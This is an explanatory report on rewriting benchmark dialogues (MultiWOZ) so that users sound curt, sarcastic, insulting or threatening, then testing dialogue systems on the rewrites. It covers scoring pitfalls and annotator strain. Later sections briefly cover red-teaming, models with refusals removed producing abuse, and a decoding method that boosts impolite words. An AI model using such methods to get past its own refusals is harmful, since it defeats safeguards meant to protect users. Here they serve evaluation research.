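# Rewriting benchmark dialogues in harsher user styles to test conversational systems

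## What is rewritten, and why benchmarks need harsher users

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that completes a defined task, such as booking a train or finding a restaurant, through conversation with a user. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of dialogues with a method for scoring the system's replies. The users in these dialogues are nearly all polite. Real users can also be curt, impatient, sarcastic, insulting or threatening, and this report calls all of these styles "harsh". To test how a system performs with harsh users, a researcher can rewrite the user's side of an existing benchmark in a harsh style, keep the requests the same, and run the system on both versions.

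Hu, Lee and Chen (2022), in *Are Current Task-oriented Dialogue Systems Able to Satisfy Impolite Users?*, rewrote user turns in a benchmark of tourist enquiries to make them impolite. In one dialogue, "Pick me up from the hotel" became "From the hotel. Where else? Don't waste my time, OK?" In the original, the clerk answers that the taxi is booked and gives the type of car and a contact number. None of the six systems given the rewrite booked a taxi. UBAR wished the user a pleasant stay and said goodbye. AuGPT was unable to make the booking and proposed another day and time, while MinTL asked whether it could help with anything else. LABES reported an error and asked the user to repeat the request. PPTOD and DAMD apologised without offering anything.

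The example is striking but proves little by itself, because Hu and colleagues print only the replies to the rewrite. Readers cannot tell which of the six systems would have booked the taxi for the original turn. The systems also date from 2020 and 2021, and two of them build on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Their replies to the angry hotel guest are of interest now mainly because they show how the test works.

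### What the benchmark contains

The taxi dialogue comes from MultiWOZ (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 10,438 written conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre in Cambridge. A total of 1,249 crowd workers wrote the conversations, with one playing the tourist and another the clerk. This method is called Wizard of Oz because a person stands in for the machine.

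The tourist worked from a user goal, a list of instructions that software had assembled at random and put into plain English. In one sample goal, the tourist has to find a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, book it for three people for five nights from Monday, and then find a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area. If no such restaurant exists, the tourist has to ask for a British one.

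The details in a goal are given as slots and values. A slot is an attribute, such as price range, and a value, such as "moderate", fills it. Some slots narrow a search (area, price range), and others hold facts the user wants to hear (phone number, postcode). Hu and colleagues rewrote dialogues from *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), a version of the data with corrected annotations in 17.3% of the utterances. In that version, a taxi has four slots: departure, destination, arrival time and leaving time.

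The clerk entered the user's wishes into a web form, which searched a database of hotels, restaurants, trains and attractions. The entries in the form make up the dialogue state, a running record of what the user has asked for. Each dialogue in the published data consists of a goal, the turns of both speakers, and the dialogue state at every turn. A harsh rewrite changes only the user's turns.

### How a system earns its score

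In the standard procedure, the system receives the recorded dialogue up to some user turn and writes the next reply. It then moves on to the next recorded turn, which is the same whatever the system has just written. Before scoring, researchers replace names, addresses and similar details in the replies with placeholders, so a reply reads roughly "NAME is located at ADDRESS".

Two of the measures concern the task. Inform is the percentage of dialogues in which the system offered an entity (a hotel, a restaurant, a train) that fits the user's goal. If a dialogue covers several domains, the system must do this in each one. Success is the percentage of dialogues in which the system also gave every detail the user was supposed to obtain.

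In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) work through an example in which the user wants the address and postcode of a cheap Chinese restaurant, and four restaurants in the database qualify. In its first reply, UBAR gives the number of matches and asks about the area, without offering a restaurant. Its second reply contains placeholders for a name and an address. The scoring program then searches the database with the current dialogue state (Chinese, cheap, centre) and finds three restaurants, all among the four, so the dialogue counts towards Inform. The third reply supplies the postcode, so the dialogue also counts towards Success.

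In this case, neither the user nor UBAR ever mentioned the centre; that value came from a reply by the recorded clerk. The recording can thus repair a conversation that the system has spoiled. If a system answers a harsh user's rude turn with "goodbye", its next turn still follows a dialogue in which a competent clerk has dealt with the matter. But the procedure is strict in that a system usually has only one suitable turn at which to name the restaurant, and missing it can make the whole dialogue fail.

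The third measure, BLEU, scores how closely the system's reply matches the human clerk's reply in short word sequences, on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers use it as a rough gauge of fluency. It is rough because a clerk can answer well in many ways and MultiWOZ records only one. It is harder to apply to harsh rewrites because the clerk's recorded reply was written for the polite original. A system that begins by apologizing to an angry user may well score lower, even if the apology is sensible.

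The Combined score adds the three up. Mehri, Srinivasan and Eskenazi (2019), in *Structured Fusion Networks for Dialog*, give the formula that Hu and colleagues adopted:

Combined = (Inform + Success) × 0.5 + BLEU

UBAR scored 85.5 on Inform, 68.3 on Success and 15.1 on BLEU on the original versions of the dialogues that Hu and colleagues had rewritten. Its Combined score was (85.5 + 68.3) × 0.5 + 15.1 = 92.0. The Combined score can in principle reach 200, so it is not a percentage. It gives one point of BLEU as much weight as two points of Inform, so a change in wording alone can move the total noticeably.

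A score of 100 is also not a realistic target for Inform and Success. When Nekvinda and Dušek scored the human clerks' own replies, they got 93.7 and 90.9. They also found that published scores depended heavily on each team's scoring program. DAMD's Inform score was reported as 76.3 but was 57.9 under their common program. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, but the measures have stayed in use, for example in *Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

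### Why the recorded users are polite

Before rewriting anything, Hu and colleagues ran the user turns of MultiWOZ 2.2 through a politeness classifier from Stanford University. It labelled 99% of them polite.

The 99% figure needs careful interpretation because the classifier was trained on Wikipedia requests, which differ from a tourist's questions about trains. Its "polite" label must also cover many turns that are merely neutral, and Hu and colleagues themselves describe the original turns as "polite or neutral". "Pick me up from the hotel", for example, has no "please" and is strictly an order. The figure still supports the claim that rudeness is nearly absent from the data, which is enough to motivate the test. Systems trained on MultiWOZ see almost no harsh users, and the standard test set has none, so a good score doesn't measure how well a system handles them.

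This is unsurprising given how the data was collected. The tourists were played by paid workers who had no real trip at stake, and their instructions already named an alternative in case the restaurant they wanted did not exist. Several workers could contribute to one dialogue, each reading the history before adding a turn, so anger had little chance to build up. Budzianowski and colleagues also corrected or deleted very short utterances to improve quality, and they admitted only fully successful dialogues to the test set. Both decisions make sense for a benchmark, but impatient people sometimes write very short utterances, and failed requests can be what makes them impatient.

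Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) objected to such well-behaved users before Hu and colleagues did. In *RADDLE*, they complained that existing benchmarks assume a "perfect" user, whose every utterance is precise, concise and unambiguous. They had user turns from MultiWOZ paraphrased, made wordier, shortened, or given typing errors. The shortened version of a polite question about a college's postcode and address is "Give me address and postcode", which is curt even though nobody set out to be rude. Harsh rewrites overlap with these changes because they usually alter length and phrasing too.

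### Style transfer, turned on the user

Text style transfer is the task of rewriting a text to change its style while keeping its content the same. Mukherjee and Dušek (2024), in *Text Style Transfer*, define it as taking a text x in style S and producing a text x̂ in a different style S′ that preserves the style-independent content of x. Style here means the manner of expression, and content means the subject matter.

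Style and content are hard to separate. One of Mukherjee and Dušek's examples turns "Shut up! the video is starting!" into "Please be quiet, the video will begin shortly." The rewrite is more polite, but it also changes the video's start from now to soon. They note that, on the usual automatic measures, methods that get better at matching the target style tend to score lower on content preservation (the degree to which the rewrite keeps the original meaning).

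In work on dialogue, researchers had mostly used the technique to make the system's replies friendlier. Niu and Bansal (2018) worked on generating polite replies in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, and Madaan, Setlur and colleagues (2020) made converting non-polite sentences into polite ones a task in its own right in *Politeness Transfer*. They use "non-polite" to mean neutral rather than impolite, so their method mostly has to find places to add a courteous phrase.

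In *Polite Chatbot*, Mukherjee, Hudeček and Dušek (2023) trained a model to make neutral sentences polite, used it to rewrite the replies in a collection of everyday conversations, and trained a chatbot on the result. When asked whether a shop has a certain Hemingway novel, the chatbot confirms that it does, offers a look at the book and adds "please let me know". Human judges rated its politeness at 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.90 for the same chatbot trained on the unaltered conversations. But they rated how well its replies fitted the context at 2.94, compared with 3.74.

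Chatbot replies are rewritten to make them more polite, whereas user turns are rewritten to make them harsher and so test a system. Losing some content from a polite reply makes the chatbot somewhat worse, but if a harsh user turn loses part of the original request, the system under test may receive a lower score for not doing something the user no longer asks for.

### The paired comparison

The test itself is simple. Every dialogue exists twice, as an original and as a harsh rewrite, with the same user goal, the same database and the same recorded replies. The same system processes both versions and the same program scores them. If the score on the rewrites is lower, the experimenter puts the difference down to style:

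effect of harsh style = score on originals − score on harsh rewrites

Comparing each dialogue with its own rewrite is better than comparing the average scores of separate rude and polite dialogues. Rude users may have more complicated requests, or they may be rude because the system has already failed them, and either would lower the score regardless of tone. Both dialogues in a pair make the same request, so its difficulty can't explain a difference in their scores. Many quirks of the scoring program also cancel out, which matters given what Nekvinda and Dušek found. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, all six systems had a lower Combined score on the rewrites, by between 7.5% and 15.8%.

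Attributing such a drop to rude users requires three assumptions, and the taxi example gives reason to doubt each one.

One assumption is that the request is unchanged, but the rewrite drops "Pick me up" and states only the place. A person who had read the conversation so far would presumably understand that the user wanted a taxi, and the people who wrote the harsh versions could see the whole conversation. Still, a system that fails here may have failed because the verb was missing.

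It must also be true that nothing except harshness changed. The original is a single command of six words. The rewrite has ten words, spread over a fragment, a rhetorical question and a warning. Any unusual phrasing might throw off a system that has learned from thousands of tidy requests, whether or not the phrasing is rude. The remedy is a control: a neutral rewrite, which paraphrases the original without making it harsh. The total difference then splits into two parts,

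(originals − neutral rewrites) + (neutral rewrites − harsh rewrites),

and only the part in the second pair of brackets belongs to harshness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system scores 90 on the originals, 86 on neutral rewrites and 80 on harsh ones. Rewriting as such would account for four of the ten lost points. Hu and colleagues had two test sets, the originals and the harsh rewrites, so their design does not allow this split.

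The remaining assumption is that the rewrite resembles what harsh users actually write. Unlike the other assumptions, this one isn't needed for the comparison to be sound. If the request is intact and only the tone has changed, then the tone caused the drop, even if no customer has ever sounded like that. But predicting how a system will fare with its own angry customers does require the resemblance. In the taxi dialogue, the resemblance is open to doubt because the words come from someone who was asked to imagine being in a bad mood, and the user who snaps "Where else?" will continue with the next recorded turn even if the system has just said goodbye.

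## Having people write the harsh versions

Customers can be rude in different ways. The taxi passenger snaps "Where else?", but another customer might only leave out "please", and a third might threaten to have the clerk dismissed. Researchers have to choose which kinds of rudeness they want before anyone starts writing, because each kind changes a sentence differently and may cause a system to make errors for different reasons.

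### Kinds of harshness

Much of the research on rudeness goes back to the politeness theory of the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. They start from "face", a person's public self-image. People want others to approve of them (positive face) and not to impose on them (negative face). Any request imposes on the hearer, so speakers soften it by apologising, hedging or asking indirectly. They can also make up for it with thanks or praise.

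Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, measured how much such softening affects how polite a request seems. Five people rated the politeness of each of 4,353 requests between Wikipedia editors, and the scores were scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Requests that expressed gratitude averaged 0.87, and those with "please" in mid-sentence averaged 0.49. But requests that began with "please", as in "Please do not remove warnings", averaged −0.30, and those with blunt openings, such as "So can you retrieve it or not?", averaged −0.43.

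Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained the classifier that labelled 99% of MultiWOZ's user turns polite. They used only the most polite and least polite quarters of the requests, so the classifier has no label for a neutral request, which helps to explain the 99%.

The linguist Jonathan Culpeper reversed the theory and listed ways of attacking face. His taxonomy, set out in Lancaster University's *Strategies*, includes bluntness where the situation calls for tact, withheld politeness (no "thank you" for a present), name-calling and swearing, ridicule, frightening the other person, and sarcasm, which he defines as obviously insincere politeness. In *A corpus-based exploration of British English impoliteness formulae*, Culpeper, van Dorst and Gillings (2025) use a finer list of set phrases, with entries for dismissals ("get lost"), threats, and "message enforcers" such as "do you understand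 me?"

In research on service work, *Dysfunctional customer behavior influences on employees' emotional labor* distinguishes verbal abuse, such as sarcasm, yelling and swearing, from disproportionate demands and illegitimate complaints. Only verbal abuse suits a rewriting test, because a customer who demands a free upgrade, for example, no longer has the same goal as the user in the original dialogue. *Emotional Intelligence Mitigates the Effects of Customer Incivility on Surface Acting* describes a milder category, customer incivility, as low-intensity rudeness with ambiguous intent, such as blaming employees for problems they did not cause. For more severe behavior, *Measuring customer aggression* groups yelling, demeaning, threatening and insulting together, apart from physical and silent intimidation, which has no counterpart in a typed dialogue.

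Five kinds of harshness are worth distinguishing when rewriting dialogues. Each example below is an invented rewrite of "Could you please find me a train to Cambridge on Tuesday?"

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing courtesy | The softening words disappear | "Find me a train to Cambridge on Tuesday." |
| Urging | The user presses for speed | "Find me a train to Cambridge on Tuesday. Hurry up, I need this now." |
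| Sarcasm | Polite words become obviously insincere | "Would you be so very kind as to find me a train to Cambridge on Tuesday, if that isn't beyond you?" |
| Insult | The user attacks the clerk | "Find me a train to Cambridge on Tuesday, you halfwit." |
| Threat | The user announces a harmful consequence | "Find me a train to Cambridge on Tuesday or I'll report you to your manager." |

Each version asks for the same train but could cause a different error. A system might take the "now" in the urging example for a departure time. The sarcastic version contains more polite words than the original, so a program that looks for them could score it as courteous. The threat mentions a second action, and a system might handle the complaint but not the train request.

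The five kinds don't form a neat scale from mild to severe. Lancaster University explains that one theory predicts direct rudeness offends more, while another predicts a hinted insult does, and the two studies it cites had mixed results. Swearwords are also a poor guide. Culpeper and colleagues checked samples of set phrases in recorded British conversation and found that "shut up" occurred in an impolite context 91% of the time, compared with 45% for curses like "damn you", most of which used a stronger verb.

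### How Hu and colleagues built their corpus

Hu and colleagues recruited eight native English speakers to rewrite user turns from MultiWOZ 2.2. An annotation tool showed the writers the whole conversation, with the speakers labelled "Customer" and "Customer Service Agent (CSA)". The writers had to make everything the customer wrote impolite while keeping it fluent and as close as possible to the original content.

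The tool also gave the writer a scenario to play. There were six, and they asked the writer to imagine that the customer was:

- a sarcastic person in a bad mood
- an impatient person who wants the information fast
- someone in a bad mood because of a recent misfortune, such as an argument with a spouse
- someone tired and hungry after a long-haul flight who needs the information fast
- a "spoilt-brat" with a lot of money
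- someone asking for help for the third time, after getting wrong information before

The writers periodically rated one another's work, with two of them scoring each turn on three five-point scales. Politeness ran from 1 (clearly impolite) to 5 (clearly polite), content preservation from 1 (very different from the original) to 5 (the same), and fluency from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (perfect). A turn counted as impolite if it scored 2 or lower for politeness, and a dialogue counted as impolite if at least half of its user turns did. Writers revised any dialogue that fell short until it passed. They never saw their own scores, so that they would not tailor their writing to them.

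The finished corpus has 1,573 dialogues with 10,667 user turns. If the eight writers shared the work evenly, each rewrote about 200 dialogues and 1,300 turns. The mean ratings were 1.96 for politeness, 4.68 for content preservation and 4.67 for fluency. "Please", "thank", "would" and "help" were among the most frequent words in the originals, while "find", "get", "give", "hurry" and "fast" were prominent in the rewrites. Hu and colleagues neither encouraged nor forbade offensive language, and some writers used "idiot", "stupid" and stronger words.

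Two printed dialogues illustrate the range. In one, which had an average politeness score of 1.0, the customer asks whether finding a train is "too hard for the idiot CSA" and finishes with "I said get lost." In the other, which scored 1.8, a tired customer orders a taxi and tells the clerk to "show your respect and do it fast". That customer complains a lot but uses almost no abusive words.

Hu and colleagues describe their sample of dialogues as random, yet they count 107 hospital dialogues both in their corpus and in the whole of MultiWOZ 2.2. A random sample of this size would have contained about 20. This matters little, because hospital dialogues are still under 7% of the corpus. The size of the sample is more of a concern. Budzianowski and colleagues had set aside 1,000 MultiWOZ dialogues for testing, so at least 573 of the rewritten ones must come from the portions that developers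 use to train or tune their systems. A system may do better on originals it was trained or tuned on, which would make the gap between originals and rewrites look too wide.

### What the instructions put into the data

The scenarios gave the writers a mood for the customer, but nothing in the conversation to explain it. The recorded clerk is mostly helpful, and the customer is angry about a flight or a quarrel at home. Only the third-time caller has a grievance against the service, and it concerns earlier calls that aren't in the dialogue. Writers could still find fault with the clerk's replies, and one customer calls the clerk a "clown" over an arrival time the customer had never mentioned. But nothing makes the anger rise or fade. Customers stay rude even after getting what they asked for, because the original dialogue ends with thanks and the writer has to make that impolite too. Hu and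 colleagues give frustration with irrelevant replies as one reason for studying impolite users, but this procedure is least able to produce that kind of impoliteness.

Some of the instructions' wording also seems to have ended up in the rewrites. Travellers do not normally address a clerk as "CSA", but the writers had the abbreviation on their screens. Two of the six scenarios contain the word "fast", and three contain "get". Both words are among the most frequent in the rewrites, so the keyword list partly reflects what the researchers wrote and is risky to use as evidence of how impatient people talk.

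Hu and colleagues recognised that it would be unnatural for every turn to be impolite, so they set the minimum at 50%. This did not stop writers from being rude throughout, and a mean of 1.96 suggests that many were. A dialogue went back if it was too polite, but the procedure set no minimum for content preservation or fluency, so it favoured a sharper insult over a more faithful request when a writer had to choose between them.

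Rudeness is much rarer in ordinary conversation than in the rewritten corpus. Culpeper and colleagues searched 11.5 million words of conversation for eight rude formulae and found 1,502 instances, or about one in every 7,700 words. Of the instances they checked, 63% occurred in an impolite context. The comparison is loose because the speakers knew they were being recorded, most had no complaint to make, and the searches missed rudeness that didn't use a set phrase. Even so, an average user turn in the rewritten corpus is ruder than almost anything in those recordings.

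The density of harsh turns affects the score because one missed turn can fail a whole dialogue on Inform or Success. If each harsh turn independently had a 3% chance of causing such a failure (an invented figure), a dialogue with seven harsh turns would fail 19% of the time (1 − 0.97⁷). Seven is about the average number of user turns per dialogue in the corpus. A system that handles a single harsh turn fairly well could therefore look fragile on this test.

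With only eight writers rewriting about 1,300 turns each, one writer's favourite phrase can also recur hundreds of times. The writers read each other's work when rating it. Hu and colleagues note that this may have taught them new ways to be impolite, but it may equally have made their styles more alike. By comparison, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had 257 people, drawn to match the US population, rewrite about ten office emails each to make them more polite. The participants added "please", expressed thanks, used positive words and opened with greetings.

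The emails also show how hard it is for a writer to change politeness alone. Pei and Jurgens found that the rewrites had 26% more words and 36% more sentences than the originals, and automatic classifiers scored them as much more formal and more positive. Harsh rewrites bring similar side effects, so the test needs neutral rewrites by the same writers as a control. It would also help to record the writer and scenario for each dialogue and report separate scores for each writer and each scenario. Hu and colleagues pooled their six scenarios, so readers can't tell whether sarcasm does more damage than haste.

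### Whether raters agree on what is rude

The 50% rule depends on two people's opinion of each turn. Hu and colleagues report how well their judges agreed about the systems' replies, but they give only averages for the politeness of the rewrites. Other studies give some idea of how much agreement to expect.

Raters agree more often about requests that are clearly rude or clearly polite than about those in between. In the Wikipedia requests that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues collected, all five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for 62% of the rudest quarter and 51% of the politest, but for only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. Pei and Jurgens had 506 people rate emails for politeness and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the disagreement varied with age and education. On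 a five-point scale, people in their early fifties rated the same email about 0.3 points more polite than people aged 18 to 25 did, and people with a graduate degree rated it slightly less polite than people whose education ended with high school.

Training and context can improve on this. After a joint practice session, Culpeper and colleagues rated 231 instances of rude formulae themselves and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 (the measure again runs up to 1). They had to do the work twice because their first set of extracts didn't show who was speaking. They still differed over "shut up", which one of them judged impolite every time and another only 73% of the time.

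The eight writers could see the whole conversation, and the peer rating was partly meant to align their standards, so their agreement may well have been higher than 0.43. But if raters disagree about mild rudeness but not gross rudeness, a writer whose dialogue is sent back for revision can easily get it approved by adding an insult. Curt or drily sarcastic turns are less likely to be approved because they are easy to mistake for neutral ones.

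### Strain and cost

Writing abuse for hours can be unpleasant, though no study in this area has measured its effect on people who rewrite benchmark dialogues. The closest evidence involves heavier material, which people read and rated but did not write. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers asked people rating toxic text how the task affected their well-being compared with similar tasks without such text. Going by each person's most negative answer, 30% said it had a much worse effect and 32% a somewhat worse one.

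Writing hostile text can also make people feel guilty. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), participants tried to provoke a chatbot into breaking its rules, and one commented that they felt bad about some of the negative things they had said, which they did not believe. *AURA* (2024) reports interviews with people who moderate content or red-team AI models (deliberately attack them to find faults). They described poor sleep and intrusive thoughts long after the work, and the better they were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

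In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) compare such workers to actors, some of whom take a character's thoughts or symptoms home with them. They also cite an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual learner showed physical signs of stress, even when the learner existed only as text. But they note that the red-teamers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about the task.

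Telling an imaginary clerk to hurry up is much less disturbing than moderating violent images. Most people would probably find it funny to write a few dialogues as a spoilt brat or a furious caller, but writing two hundred may become upsetting. The usual precautions are easy to adopt. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends explaining the purpose of the research, limiting the work to three hours a day, taking regular breaks and holding meetings where people can raise problems. Pendse and colleagues suggest using a separate user profile for the hostile work and "de-roling", a theatre routine for stepping out of a character. It is uncertain how well these measures protect people, since *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) finds little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. Hu and colleagues mention no such measures for their writers.

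They also give no hours or rates of pay, though they call the work "laborious and expensive". The cost can be roughly estimated from Pei and Jurgens, who paid $12 an hour and whose participants typically took 13 minutes to rate 50 comments for offensiveness, or about 16 seconds each. At that speed, two ratings for each of the 10,667 turns would take about 92 hours. If writing a turn takes a minute, which is a guess, the rewriting adds 178 hours. The total is 270 hours and a little over $3,200, before any revisions. It would be higher with better pay. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) paid twenty people £16 an hour over four months to write entries for a hate speech dataset.

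A research group can afford that once, but the rewrites cover only one benchmark. The group would have to pay for more writing to add a new benchmark, another language or a set of neutral controls. The 1,573 dialogues are also only about 15% of MultiWOZ, too few to train a conversational system on, so Hu and colleagues used them to teach a language model to rewrite the rest.

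## Having a model write the harsh versions

Researchers can generate harsh user turns in four ways. They can train a model on human rewrites (as Hu and colleagues did), train one on unpaired rude and polite texts, prompt a language model for a rude version, or add a rude sentence before the original. The choice depends largely on what material is available.

| Method | What it needs | Where it suits |
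|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on pairs | Thousands of originals with human rewrites | Extending a corpus that people have begun |
| Transfer without pairs | One collection of polite text and one of rude text | Copying the tone of real complaints that have no polite version |
| Prompting a language model | A description of the style, or a few examples | New styles, languages and benchmarks, and neutral rewrites |
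| Rude prefix | A few rude sentences | Texts whose wording must not change, such as exam questions |

### Training on the writers' pairs

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large and BART-large, two 2020 language models that turn one text into another. In each example, the input was a user turn from MultiWOZ and the target was the human rewrite of that turn.

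For comparison, they trained DAST, a 2019 model designed for style transfer without paired sentences. Such a model learns from a collection of polite sentences and a collection of rude ones, with no indication of which correspond. This would suit a company that has years of angry complaints on file but no polite versions of them.

Hu and colleagues scored the output on three automatic measures that are common in style transfer research. Style accuracy is the percentage of rewrites that a classifier labels impolite. BLEU here compares each rewrite with the original user turn to gauge how well the content was preserved. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the language model GPT-2, and should be low for fluent text. The overall score, G-Mean, is the geometric mean of accuracy, BLEU and the inverse of perplexity.

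| Model | Style accuracy (%) | BLEU | Perplexity | G-Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 85.3 | 43.4 | 6.3 | 8.38 |
| BART-large | 96.4 | 37.6 | 6.2 | 8.36 |
| DAST | 73.6 | 25.4 | 28.5 | 4.03 |

The other columns are enough to recompute the G-Mean of the two leading models:

T5-large: (85.3 × 43.4 ÷ 6.3)^(1/3) = 587.6^(1/3) = 8.38

BART-large: (96.4 × 37.6 ÷ 6.2)^(1/3) = 584.6^(1/3) = 8.36

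Hu and colleagues named T5 the best on this score and used it to rewrite the rest of MultiWOZ, but the models are effectively tied. They report perplexities to only one decimal place, so rounding alone could reverse the order.

BART and T5 tie because the formula multiplies the scores, so BART's 13% higher accuracy almost cancels T5's 15% higher BLEU. The classifier labelled about one in seven of T5's rewritten turns as polite, compared with one in 28 of BART's. T5 also kept more of the original wording. These two results are probably connected, since a turn that the model barely changes stays polite and has a high BLEU.

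T5 clearly leaves more turns polite than BART does, which makes a harsh test set too mild. If a rewritten turn loses part of its request, the test is wrong. It is unclear whether BART makes this mistake more often than T5, because BART's lower BLEU could come from lost details or just from freer phrasing.

DAST did worst on every measure, but this is weak evidence against style transfer without pairs. Hu and colleagues suggest two explanations. DAST didn't use the pairs, and it learned only from their small corpus, while T5 and BART had already learned from far more text. The comparison can't separate these two effects. Also, most of the reason for DAST's lower G-Mean is its perplexity. With T5's perplexity of 6.3, its G-Mean would have been 6.67.

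### How the automatic measures mislead

Hu and colleagues measured style accuracy with a version of BERT, an older language model, which they trained on the same originals and rewrites. It therefore learned to recognize rudeness from the same eight writers T5 and BART were imitating. A rewrite containing "hurry" or "CSA" may pass because it resembles the training examples, while a dry remark in a style none of the eight used may fail. BART's 96.4% is good evidence that its output resembles the writers' work, but weaker evidence that other people would find it rude. Hu and colleagues report no human ratings of the generated turns.

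Scoring a rewrite by its BLEU against the original rewards copying. *Style Transfer for Texts* (2019) points out that a model that returns its input unchanged gets the maximum BLEU without transferring any style. BLEU also barely penalizes the errors that matter most in a booking. Suppose the original turn is "I need a taxi from Clare College that arrives by 18:00." A rewrite that only changes the time to 19:00 has a BLEU of about 83, even though the user would arrive an hour late. "Cab from Clare College, there by 6 pm. Move it." makes the right request, but it shares no run of four words with the original, so it scores zero under the standard formula.

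Comparing the output with human rewrites instead of the original does not fully solve this. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019) tried it on the task of changing the sentiment of Yelp reviews. Unchanged sentences had a much higher BLEU score than the best models' output.

More recently, *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) checked measures of content preservation against human ratings. Outputs with higher BLEU against the source text tended to get slightly lower ratings overall (correlation −0.17) and clearly lower ratings when the task was removing toxicity (−0.45). For politeness, the correlation was −0.1 and not statistically significant. Given these results, T5's lead of 5.8 BLEU points is very weak evidence that it kept more of the requests.

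Perplexity favours bland text. "From the hotel. Where else?" is probably harder to predict than "I would like a taxi from the hotel", and inventive insults are harder still. A model that attaches the same stock complaint to every request could therefore score well. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) also warns that perplexity can mislead when the style differs from that of the scoring model's training data.

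Combining the three averages can also give a useless system a high score. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020) describes a deliberately useless system that copies some of its inputs and replaces the others with random sentences in the target style. This system beat the best real ones when the researchers combined corpus-wide averages.

G-Mean has the same weakness. Suppose a system copied half of the MultiWOZ turns and replaced the other half with random rude sentences of similar length. Its accuracy and BLEU would both be about 50. With T5's perplexity, its G-Mean would be 7.35, far above DAST's, even though none of its rewrites would be usable. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* addresses this by combining each sentence's scores before averaging. Both kinds of output then score low, the copied turns because they fail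 on style and the rude sentences because they fail on content.

### Prompting a language model

A researcher can prompt a large language model to write the harsh versions without paired data or training. The researcher describes the style in the prompt ("impatient and curt, same request, same details") or includes a few examples, and can switch from sarcasm to threats by changing a sentence.

Having a model write the harsh versions works well when the harshness is mild. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o rewrite the user turns of chatbot conversations to show low agreeableness, a personality trait they associate with scepticism and directness. After dropping about 5% of the rewrites for reasons such as malformed output or excessive length, they checked 100 random examples by hand and found that 95% showed the intended personality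 and 95% kept their content.

An error rate of 5% is still a problem for a test set. If 5% of rewritten turns lose content and the errors are independent, about 30% of dialogues with seven user turns will contain at least one faulty turn (1 − 0.95⁷). Researchers therefore have to filter the rewrites before using them.

The results for stronger abuse are less consistent. Language models rarely refuse ordinary paraphrasing. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model asked to reword benchmark questions neutrally refused 31 of 53,966 (about 0.06%), typically because the question contained explicit language. But *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 showed reluctance or failure when prompted for explicitly toxic text. Neither study gives a refusal rate for merely rude text, which is what most harsh rewrites require.

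Refusals can bias a test without anyone noticing. If a model writes curt turns readily but refuses half of the threats, the test set will be milder than planned. A refusal can also end up in the data as a user turn, so that the simulated customer tells the clerk, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Counting refusals separately for each kind of harshness would reveal the bias.

A model may also comply but write something too mild. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, prompted two small Llama models for polite, neutral or impolite text and had GPT-4o judge the results. The larger model produced the requested level 56.7% of the time and the smaller one 49.5%, where guessing would give about a third. When they prompted for toxic text, almost none of the output was toxic (recall was 0.5%). These were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions.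 That probably explains their failures more than any safety training does, and chat models may do much better.

An and colleagues' remedy is to make the model more likely to choose impolite words. They first calculate which words are unusually common in impolite text. The model scores every possible next word as it writes, and their method adds a fixed bonus to the most typically impolite words among the highest-scoring candidates. Accuracy rose to 77.2% for the larger model and 79.2% for the smaller one, and recall for toxic text rose to 38.5%. The method needs access to the model's word scores, which many commercial services don't provide. It would presumably help more with insults than with sarcasm, which often uses polite words.

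Language models write more politely than people do, even when no one requests a particular tone. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared comments by people and by models in online discussions. A generic model's comments scored 0.080 lower on toxicity than human comments on average, and their average score rose by only 0.012 when the model joined a thread with more human discussion. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), simulated users relied heavily on phrases such as "Could you" and "May I ask".

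*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns as a simulated customer were short, compared with 29.0% of human turns. A prompt for curt rewrites should therefore set a word limit, since a model told only to "be curt" may write a long turn saying the user is in a hurry.

### Stock insults and caricature

Models that do write abuse often repeat themselves. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had several models, in versions that no longer refused, rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. Qwen3-32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most frequent term in comparable human data occurred 6,080 times. The number of different insults was closer, with 293 to 386 for the models and 390 for people.

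The repetition varied between models. The most frequent term accounted for 56% of the uses of the top five terms in Qwen3-32B's text, compared with 41% in Llama 3 8B's and 42% in the human text. Pletenev and colleagues also tried negative film reviews as source sentences. Models trained on these rewrites to remove toxicity preserved meaning less well, and the researchers concluded that adding abuse to an already negative text often distorts it. The subject of the reviews may also have contributed, because the test sentences were not film reviews. Still, the finding suggests taking extra care with user turns that already contain a complaint.

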